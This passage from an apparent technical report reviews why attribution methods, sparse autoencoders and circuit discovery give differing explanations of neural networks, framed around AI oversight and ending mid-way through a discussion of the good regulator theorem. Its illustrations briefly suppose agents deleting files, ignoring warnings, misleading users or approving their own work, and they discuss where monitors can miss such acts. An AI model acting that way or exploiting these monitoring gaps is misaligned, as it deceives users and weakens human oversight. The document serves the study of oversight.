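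A separate study asked 25 researchers and industry practitioners which of two explanations they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose the KernelSHAP method 66.7% of the time and the gradient × input method 7.0% of the time. They often cited the theory behind a method or how recently its paper had appeared (33%), or said that one explanation matched their intuition better (32%). Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb to choose a method, 36% had no way to choose, and 14% suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

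### Measurements from 2026

Attribution methods also disagree on newer models. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) applied five methods to three networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. No pair of methods had an average rank correlation above 0.373, and one pair averaged −0.021.

Zhou and colleagues also compared each method's top 20 positions. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. The highest score was 0.494, which corresponds to about 13 shared positions. But for two of the five proteins, all the methods usually missed the known binding sites, so agreement between methods wouldn't have shown that they were right about the biology.

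The choice of method can also change which model seems better. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much their heat maps changed during the last phase of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after that phase. The table shows the overlap between the earlier and later maps, where 1 means no change.

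| Network | Overlap using LayerCAM | Overlap using Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 had the most stable under Grad-CAM++. These results contradict each other only if they are read as claims about stability in general rather than stability under a particular method. ResNet50V2 had the least stable explanations under both methods.

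The same method can also give different explanations for different models that make the same prediction. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) applied SHAP to pairs of models that made identical predictions. Across 24 datasets, 35.4% of the pairs had explanations with a rank correlation below 0.5. Explanations agreed much more between two models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, than between a tree-based model and a linear one, which can't represent one feature changing the effect of another. These explanations don't contradict each other, because each describes a different model. The rest of this section is about explanations of a single model.

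### Eight methods, one formula

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods are versions of the same calculation. Each one replaces the network f with a simple model g that behaves like f near the input x₀. The simple model is linear, with one weight per feature, and the weights are the attribution scores. In symbols,

g* = the g in G that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z.

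G is the set of simple models allowed, and ξ is a random change to the input. The distribution Z determines how often each change is drawn, which defines the neighborhood of x₀. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on a changed input. The eight methods differ only in their neighborhood and loss.

| Method | Neighborhood of x₀ | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₀ plus vanishingly small noise | Slope of f |
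| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus noise of a chosen size | Slope of f |
| C-LIME | x₀ plus noise of a chosen size | Output of f |
| Gradient × input | x₀ multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slope of f |
| Integrated gradients | x₀ multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slope of f |
| LIME | x₀ with random sets of features at zero, mostly small sets | Output of f |
| KernelSHAP | As for LIME, with different weights on the sets | Output of f |
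| Occlusion | x₀ with one feature at zero | Drop in the output of f |

SmoothGrad is one example. A linear model with weights w has slope w everywhere, so the loss is the average squared distance between w and the gradient of f at the noisy points. The mean minimizes this distance, so the best w is the average gradient of f over the noisy points, which is the definition of SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, this average approaches the gradient at x₀.

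Integrated gradients and gradient × input scale the input, so each feature's slope is multiplied by that feature's value. This can reverse the ranking of features even when the network is linear. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), the gradient is (2, 1), but gradient × input gives (2, 10).

The formula explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues had found in a network trained to predict criminal defendants' risk scores. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs strongly disagreed. Both methods in the first pair add noise to the input, while both in the second scale it.

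The neighborhood and the loss together act like a distortion measure in compression. They determine how much each error in the simple model counts, and errors outside the neighborhood don't count at all. The restriction to one weight per feature limits how much the explanation can contain, like the page limit. Two networks that behave identically throughout the neighborhood get the same explanation, however different they are elsewhere.

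Han and colleagues exclude several methods from this account, such as DeepLIFT, which Zhou and colleagues used, and the Grad-CAM family, which includes one of the methods in the X-ray study.

### No explanation suits every neighborhood

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let

d(f, G) = the minimum over g in G of the maximum loss of g over all inputs.

The quantity d(f, G) is the worst error of the best simple model available. Under the theorem, an explanation g* has a worst error of at least d(f, G) in some other neighborhood, however well it fits its own.

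To prove this, we take the input x′ where g* has its largest loss and use the line from x₀ to x′ as the new neighborhood. The largest loss on that line is then the largest loss g* has anywhere. It is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model achieves. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero, and one explanation can fit every neighborhood.

The theorem rules out an explanation that suits every possible purpose, but it doesn't show that two realistic purposes conflict, because x′ may be far from any input an overseer cares about. An experiment offers some evidence that they can. Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much a network's predictions of life expectancy moved. The better the method, the less the predictions should move. The methods that scale the input or remove features did best when the researchers set those features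 to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise instead.

The result of testing an explanation can depend on how the test alters the input. For example, Zhou and colleagues masked the DNA positions that a method had identified as important to check whether they mattered to the prediction. This test may favor methods that also work by removing features.

### Four answers about one product

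Suppose a monitor calculates an alarm score f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is the number of files an agent deleted and x₂ is the number of warnings it ignored. If the agent deleted three files and ignored one warning, the score is 3. The baseline input, which represents nothing having happened, is (0, 0).

The gradient of f is (x₂, x₁), which is (1, 3) at this point. Multiplying each entry by its feature's value gives (3 × 1, 1 × 3) = (3, 3). For integrated gradients, both counts grow from zero in fixed proportion, passing through the points (3α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient along the way is (α, 3α), so the scores are

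files: 3 × ∫ α dα = 3 × ½ = 1.5

warnings: 1 × ∫ 3α dα = 3 × ½ = 1.5.

Occlusion sets one count to zero at a time. Either change lowers the alarm score from 3 to 0, so each feature gets an attribution of 3.

| Method | Files | Warnings | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | How fast does the score rise per unit added to one count? |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 3 | How fast does the score change when one count changes by a given percentage? |
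| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | How much of the score comes from each count as both grow together from zero? |
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | How far would the score fall if one count were zero and the other stayed the same? |

All four answers follow from the formula x₁x₂, so they are all true at once. The occlusion scores add up to 6, twice the alarm score, because they describe two separate changes, either of which alone would bring the alarm score to zero.

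Gradient × input and occlusion match in this example only because of the formula. If the monitor squared the number of files, so that f = x₁²x₂, gradient × input would give (18, 9) and occlusion would give (9, 9).

Someone who knows the input still can't work out the integrated gradients from the gradient, or the gradient from the integrated gradients. A monitor that used x₁ + 3x₂ would have the same gradient as the product, (1, 3), but its integrated gradients would be (3, 3) instead of (1.5, 1.5). One that used 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ would have the same integrated gradients as the product, but its gradient would be (0.5, 1.5).

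Two attributions appear to contradict each other only when someone leaves out the question each method is used to answer. "The ignored warning mattered most" and "both mattered equally" can't both be true if "mattered" has one meaning. Even attributions with opposite signs can be compatible. If a score depends on a count x as 4x − x², then at x = 3 the gradient is −2, because a slightly higher count would lower the score. Occlusion gives +3, because setting the count to zero would also lower the score. The two explanations of the loan denial may have been compatible in the same way.

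### When a disagreement counts

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that methods which compute different quantities shouldn't be expected to agree. They use the product at (1, 1) as an example of disagreement without error. Changing only the baseline is enough to cause disagreement. In the alarm example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (3, 0) changes the integrated gradients from (1.5, 1.5) to (0, 3). The baseline and the input now have the same number of files, so the whole rise in the score comes from the warning.

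Sarpong and Commey recommend four steps before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare their baselines and the way each treats a missing feature.
3. Measure how much of the difference comes from approximation, by running each method again with more computation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks reveal no mismatch.

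In the second step, an analyst who removes a feature has to replace its value. The analyst can draw replacements from all values seen in the data, or only from those that are plausible given the other features. These two options give different scores when features are correlated. Suppose a monitor uses only the number of files an agent deleted, and this number usually rises with session length. Under the second option, session length can get credit even though the monitor ignores it, because it helps predict the number of files deleted.

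These checks would prevent many false alarms, but Sarpong and Commey go too far when they argue that if methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and occlusion agree exactly on any linear model. They differ on the alarm score because the effect of each count depends on the other count. An analyst who understands both methods can therefore learn something about the model from their disagreement.

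### Finding regions where methods agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between attribution methods to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and to dependence between features in the data. It proves that if two methods handle missing features the same way and differ only in how they credit interactions, the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of the interactions.

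The GRANITE algorithm divides the data into regions where two chosen methods agree. It tries many splits, such as "working day or not", and recalculates both explanations on each side. It keeps the split that reduces disagreement most, then repeats this within each part, up to a set number of levels.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with the model

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄,

where X₂ is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. One method averages over X₂ and gives X₁ a score of 0, because the positive and negative effects cancel. Another keeps X₂ at its actual value and gives 3x₁x₂. After a split on X₂, both methods give 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other.

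In the same model, X₃ and X₄ are dependent, and X₄ tends to be higher when X₃ is 1 than when it is −1. A method that ignores this dependence gives X₄ a score of 2x₄, while one that accounts for it adds a term for the information X₄ carries about X₃. Splitting on X₃ removes the extra term because X₃ is constant within each region.

In a test on hourly bicycle rentals, one important split separated working days, when demand peaked at rush hour, from other days, when it peaked in the afternoon. Across three types of model and four pairs of methods, 21% to 42% of the original disagreement remained after one level of splitting, and 2% to 16% remained after three levels.

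Agreement requires a longer summary. Three levels can produce eight regions, each with its own list of scores, much like a joint summary that uses extra bits to answer two questions. GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. In the alarm example, the effect of a deleted file grows steadily with the number of ignored warnings, so close agreement would take many narrow regions. Herbinger and colleagues have applied GRANITE only to data in tables, where features, unlike words in a transcript, have fixed meanings.

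*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that attribution methods agree about it. This may help a developer building a new model, but an overseer usually has to explain a model that already exists.

### Methods chosen by habit

The comparison with compression is imperfect because an attribution method's designer sets its distortion measure. In rate-distortion theory, the distortion measure represents what the reader of the summary wants. An attribution method's measure represents the overseer's goal only if the overseer chose the method to fit that goal.

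People often don't make that choice deliberately. Zhou and colleagues had a language model extract information from 3,575 papers that used such methods in genomics, and found that 86% relied on a single method without justifying it. Elangovan and Ting attribute the popularity of Grad-CAM in medical imaging to convention. Some participants in Krishna and colleagues' study chose LIME or KernelSHAP because those were the methods they used for tables. Krishna and colleagues asked participants which explanation they would rely on but didn't specify what they would use it for, so the study can't show whether a purpose would have changed their choice.

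Disagreement between attribution methods is therefore good evidence that different distortion measures produce different summaries of the same prediction, but weak evidence that overseers' different goals do. Suppose a safety reviewer wants to know whether a coding agent would still have deleted a file if a stray comment had not been there. Occlusion comes close to testing this, but if the reviewer's software shows gradients by default, the reviewer sees a measure of something else. A product manager with a different goal who uses the same software on the same prediction will see the same scores.

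## Why feature dictionaries and circuits differ between analysts

An attribution method's designer makes most of the choices that determine its scores. Feature dictionaries and circuits leave more of these choices to the analyst, who decides how many features to look for, how to switch off parts of the network and what counts as a good fit. Two analysts can therefore describe the same target model differently, and some of the differences remain even when they make all the same choices.

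### What a sparse autoencoder preserves

An analyst gets a feature dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Leaving out a minor term, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual training objective as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f),

where x is the network's activity for one input, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and f lists the strength of each feature. S is a penalty on active features, often just the sum of their strengths, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Training looks for the dictionary with the lowest average loss over a large body of text.

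The first term measures distortion, and the second is a rough proxy for the rate. Because the distortion is squared error in the activity, a pattern's effect on the loss depends on how strong it is and how often it occurs, not on what it means.

Suppose λ is 2 and the dictionary has room for one more feature. Pattern A occurs in 10% of inputs with strength 3, pattern B occurs in 1% with strength 5, and neither overlaps with anything else. Leaving out A adds 3² = 9 to the loss each time A occurs. Including it at its best strength, 2, adds (3 − 2)² + 2 × 2 = 5. Including A therefore lowers the loss by 4 per occurrence, or 0.4 averaged over all inputs. Including B lowers it by 25 − 9 = 16 per occurrence but only 0.16 on average, so the SAE learns A. If A marks closing quotation marks and B marks an agent about to mislead its user, a safety reviewer would have chosen B.

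Some designs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing them. The most common, TopK, keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

### How dictionary size changes the features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down into simpler ones. They compared eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

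Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, and the reconstruction now includes the same information twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the angle between features as a guide. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 features. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse on text that contained it.

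Larger dictionaries also repackage information that smaller ones already contain. If a network represents three colors and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If "blue" and "square" are directions at right angles, each with strength 1, the two separate features have a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" feature gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, about 1.41, and therefore a lower penalty.

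To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 features of a first one. This "meta-SAE" broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation among the original features, so many of them were not simple combinations of its parts.

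The two color-and-shape dictionaries are equally informative, since anyone can translate between them, but a dictionary missing the "make sure" feature loses information. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which would give the analyst's goal some influence over the dictionary, but their methods don't show which size suits which task.

### Each design assumes a shape for concepts

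An SAE's design determines what kinds of regions in the space of possible activity its features can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies what three common designs assume about concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activate each feature on one side of a flat boundary, so they can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. TopK assumes concepts lie at different angles. Because it activates the same number of features for every input, it also assumes every concept varies in the same number of dimensions. Real concepts can break both assumptions. In some language models, for example, the days of the week form a circle in two dimensions, while other concepts lie along a single direction.

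Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on artificial clusters of points that stood for concepts. They scored them with F1, which combines misses and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. The ReLU and JumpReLU designs scored a perfect 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, on clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK captured 80% of a cluster's variation only when it activated more features than the cluster had dimensions.

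Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, a new design that activates features according to their distance from learned reference points. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test and found the cleanest features in a test on an image model. But it also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can split concepts too finely. The researchers don't claim it is best for every purpose.

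Two analysts using different designs could each miss a concept that the other finds. An analyst could in principle pick a design to suit a goal, but would need to know the shape of a concept before finding it.

### Oddities that come from the objective

Some strange features appear in SAEs of any design. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, whatever network it describes. One condition is that no feature can be active only when another feature is active. A dictionary with a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature would break this condition, because every labrador is a dog.

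The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. Suppose a network represents a labrador as a "dog" pattern plus an extra pattern at right angles to it, each with strength 1. Two separate features have a total strength of 2, while a single feature in the combined direction has a strength of only 1.41. Since every labrador is a dog, the SAE can replace the extra pattern's feature with the combined one without enlarging its dictionary. The "dog" feature then doesn't activate on labradors. Researchers call this feature absorption, and have seen it in a feature for words starting with S that didn't activate on "short".

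An overseer could easily misread such a dictionary. For example, if they counted an agent's file edits using a general "editing a file" feature, they might miss every edit to a test file because a more specific feature had absorbed those cases.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature such as "maths" with narrower ones such as "geometry" and "topology". Dorrell argues that this tells us little about the network, because the dictionary's training objective would produce the split even if the network represented "maths" as a single concept. With enough features, an optimal dictionary has a separate feature for every direction in which the data lie, except for activity too weak to be worth encoding. Making the dictionary larger therefore doesn't lead analysts to one final list of features.

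Dorrell checked the rule on about 14 million pairs of features from a GPT-2 SAE. No pair broke it on the kind of web text used in training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature responded to islands and beaches in ordinary text but to nested indentation in code. The choice of training text therefore also matters, and an overseer who reads coding transcripts through a general-purpose dictionary may misinterpret its features. The theory covers an idealized SAE, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

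### A new seed, and no new goal

An analyst could choose dictionary size, design and training text with a goal in mind. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, held all three fixed, including the order of the text, and changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights.

One study paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. It counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the weights that detect the feature and for the weights that rebuild the model's activity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Across nine SAEs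 for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run can therefore leave out meaningful features that another run would have found.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the problem to the objective, which has many local optima, as the information bottleneck's does. The analyst's choices still affect how much chance matters. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and ReLU dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones.

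### What the unstable features have in common

When a feature fails to reappear in a new dictionary, that dictionary may lack some information, or it may only divide the same information differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features either reappeared nearly every time or almost never did.

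The features that almost never reappeared had little effect individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of these unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones were active, and still saw much smaller effects on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned word fragments, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases.

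The unstable features also had more in common than a one-by-one comparison suggests, because together they covered much the same set of directions in every run. Two surveyors can map the same field, one with axes running north and east and the other with axes along its diagonals, and anyone who knows both sets of axes can convert between their coordinates. Much of the disagreement between seeds may likewise be a harmless difference in axes.

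A similar ambiguity arises when a model represents a concept along a smooth curve or surface. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, days and colors this way. An SAE can cover such a shape with features that each respond to one part of it. SAEs trained from different seeds can divide the shape in different places, and the resulting dictionaries may be equally valid.

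But an overseer who inspects features one at a time won't see this common structure. Average effects may also understate how much rare features matter to someone looking for rare misconduct. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

### Making dictionaries reproducible

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and the same feature strengths for each input, apart from the order and signs of the features. They prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee this, because one dictionary can allow several sets of feature strengths for the same activity.

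A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activity (2, 1) is then

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), or 1 × (1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2.

Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so a TopK design with k = 2 does not favor either. One SAE could represent the second feature as active, and another could represent the third as active.

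Nelson and colleagues prove that near-identifiability follows if reconstruction is accurate, features occur in varied enough combinations, and features that might be confused are nearly at right angles to each other. They changed TopK to meet these conditions by allowing negative strengths, penalizing overlapping features, and choosing the active features in several steps instead of one.

On artificial data with 4,096 known concepts, the overlap between the active features of two runs rose from 11% to nearly 100%. On real activity from Pythia-160M, the overlap was 40% for ordinary TopK and 63% with negative strengths alone, but only 38% with all three changes. The version with all three changes also had the lowest reconstruction error, which is the main part of the objective, so reducing that error didn't make the features more reproducible. For an image model, the best overlap was 59%, compared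 with 52% for TopK.

In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from features that had reappeared across many runs. These SAEs were more stable and lost almost no accuracy. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives conditions under which sparse coding can recover a network's individual underlying factors, and shows that recovery generally fails when the network has too few neurons for them. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It also attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, an earlier method, to different runs starting from the same weights.

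Feature dictionaries can match for reasons unrelated to the target model. SAEs must give reproducible results if they are to find a network's true features, but two overseers who use the same flawed method from the same starting point will also get matching dictionaries.

### Many circuits for one behavior

A circuit is a stronger claim than a dictionary because it is supposed to explain how a network produces a behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards of proof when the goal is fixed. When several explanations meet them, the problem is called non-identifiability.

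Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues tried every circuit in a network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as logical steps. Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. They change a step in the algorithm, make the matching change to the network's activity, and check that the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues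 tested two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on more logical functions reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. This resembles the earlier finding that networks trained on more tasks develop more similar representations, except that here the additional functions reduce the number of explanations for a single network.

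Correct records of the same episode can't contradict each other, but a claim about how a network works can go beyond what the tests recorded. Each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR by itself, so none of them is the only circuit in the network that can. Analysts make a mistake when they show that a circuit can compute XOR and then report that it is the only one that can.

Each network may still have one ideal explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, but analysts can't identify it with these tests.

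### Does the problem occur in language models?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for alternatives to one they have found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Ana and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ana". This task, indirect object identification, is a standard test for methods that find circuits. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, penalizing the reuse of connections from the first.

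The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Each produced the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off. Removing either one left the remaining network right about 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing between the two names. By these tests, each circuit looks like the explanation. The search was designed to find circuits with little overlap, so it shows that alternatives exist but not how often analysts would find them by chance.

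*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different structures may carry out the same computation. If so, two analysts who report different circuits could be describing the same mechanism, much as two SAEs can divide up the same set of directions differently.

Analysts also choose the size of the components they use to build a circuit. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits built from large components are consistent across examples of a task, but disabling such a circuit harms other tasks as much as its own. Circuits built from individual neurons mostly affect their own task, but few of the same neurons recur from one example to the next.

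Analysts also choose how to define the task, and their purpose clearly matters in that choice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average their scores over all the analyst's examples and return one circuit, without checking whether the network handles those examples the same way. A safety reviewer who treats all "unauthorized actions" as one task would get one circuit even if the network had separate mechanisms for deleting files and for approving its own work.

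### Would two analysts file the same report?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and a circuit could provide part of that description. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the final claim about a system differs when two competent analysts use the same software but choose different, defensible settings.

The target was again GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name. To find a circuit, the software scores each of the model's 32,491 connections and keeps the highest-scoring ones until the circuit performs well enough. Mahale varied seven choices:

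- the formula for scoring connections
- the way of switching off a connection, such as setting it to zero or to an average value
- the altered prompts that some of these methods use for replacement activity
- the metric for judging a circuit
- the performance a circuit must reach
- the version of the prompts
- the random seed, which here determined the sample of prompts

Every option came from published software. One scoring formula failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations of options, called specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required standard. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

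A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where the behavior was located (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it was spread. The results fell into nine classes. If n is the number of specifications in a class and N is the total, the chance that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)], summed over the classes.

F was 73.2%, and with nine classes it could not have been much above 88.9%. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of specifications, was that the behavior was spread widely and located mainly in early layers. The second most common, made in 28.5%, was that it involved few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale regards these claims as contradictory, and they are if both are meant to say where in GPT-2 the behavior is produced.

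The table shows how often pairs still disagreed when Mahale compared only specifications that had one choice in common.

| What the two specifications had in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing required | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Required performance | 70.7% |
| Scoring formula | 70.2% |
| Way of switching off connections | 70.1% |
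| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

The evaluation metric made the most difference of the seven choices, but even when analysts used the same metric, 59.4% of pairs made different claims. Circuit size, in the last row, is a result of the settings rather than one of them. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the analysts would still have named different layers 27.1% of the time.

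### How the circuits compare with random ones

To test whether the circuits carried any information, Mahale generated random circuits of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, discovered ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and random ones 42.3%, so the discovered circuits were more consistent than chance. Random circuits looked more consistent when size was ignored, with different claims in 67.7% of pairs, because a random circuit with thousands of connections touches every component in the model and always leads to the same claim. The discovered circuits were still not consistent enough for an audit, since even Mahale's loosest standard required 80% of specifications to give the same claim.

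Mahale also checked whether the circuits were versions of one mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would suggest. If so, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but this was almost exactly the rate expected from their accuracy alone. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Many of the circuits performed the task poorly, which weakens this evidence. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% across circuit sizes, and about a third of the claims came from circuits with ten connections. Two circuits whose outputs are mostly random will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the full network uses. Careful analysts might have rejected some of these circuits, so 73.2% may overstate how often they would disagree.

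The results also depend on which specifications produced a circuit. Nearly all of those that used the comprehensiveness metric did, compared with about a fifth to a third for each of the other metrics. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%. The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

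### Separating the analyst's goal from what remains

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation task by the questions the explanation must answer, the forms it may take, and how its error is measured. Two analysts who choose different tasks can reach different answers without either being wrong. If they share a task and still disagree, at least one may have made an estimation error, or several explanations may fit equally well.

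The experiments with SAE seeds and tiny networks belong to the second group because the task was the same throughout. They show that substantial disagreement can remain even when goals do not differ.

Mahale's study mixes the two groups. The metric is part of the task, and using the same one removed 13.8 of the 73.2 percentage points of disagreement, or about a fifth. The rest can't all be due to non-identifiability, because the method of switching off connections and the altered prompts still varied, and these also help define what the analyst is measuring. A limit on circuit size, in contrast, restricts the form of the explanation. In terms of compression, the metric resembles a distortion measure and the circuit's size resembles a rate. Most of the disagreement disappeared among circuits of equal size, so much of it may reflect how detailed an explanation each specification produced.

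An overseer's goal could guide some of these choices. A safety reviewer who wants to disable a behavior might prefer comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops without the circuit. A product manager who wants a smaller model that does the same job might prefer sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. Nobody has tested whether people choose metrics this way. Mahale's specifications came from a grid of software settings, so the study measures how much such choices can matter, but not how much analysts' goals influence them.

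The two sources of disagreement also interact, because a narrower goal can leave more explanations tied. If an overseer drops some of the questions an explanation must answer, every explanation that answered them all perfectly still qualifies, and others may now qualify too. Someone who only wants to predict which name GPT-2 will choose could use either of Chen and colleagues' circuits, but finding out which circuit GPT-2 normally relies on requires further tests, such as swapping in activity from other prompts. In Méloux and colleagues' small networks, several explanations passed even that kind of test.

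## What to record when the overseer's goal is not yet known

An overseer that only needed to predict a model's output may have to explain that output after an incident, and may then have only its records to work from. A theorem by Wentworth describes the least information an overseer must keep to be ready for any of a wide range of later questions.

### The original theorem

Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In their setup, the system's state S and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is "good" if it minimizes the entropy H(Z), making the outcome as predictable as possible.

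If the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing the one that is more common overall. A good regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random serves no purpose. Without this randomness, R is a function of S, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

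This result is weak because a regulator that takes the same action in every state can qualify as a model. The regulator also sees S directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. And a regulator that lets the streets fill with garbage every day could count as good, because the outcome is predictable.

Wentworth first replaced entropy with expected utility and gave the regulator only some evidence X about the state. After seeing X, the regulator has a posterior P(S|X), the probability of each possible state given X. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, every action has the same expected utility under both, so the regulator has no reason to treat them differently. It therefore acts as if it had calculated the posterior and kept only that.

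This result still describes only behavior. One critic objected that a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without modeling anything. A thermostat can do this because its task never changes.

### Writing the memory before the goal arrives

Wentworth's main repair adds a delay:

1. The overseer observes X.
2. It writes a memory M and loses access to X.
3. It learns Y, which determines how good each action is in each state.
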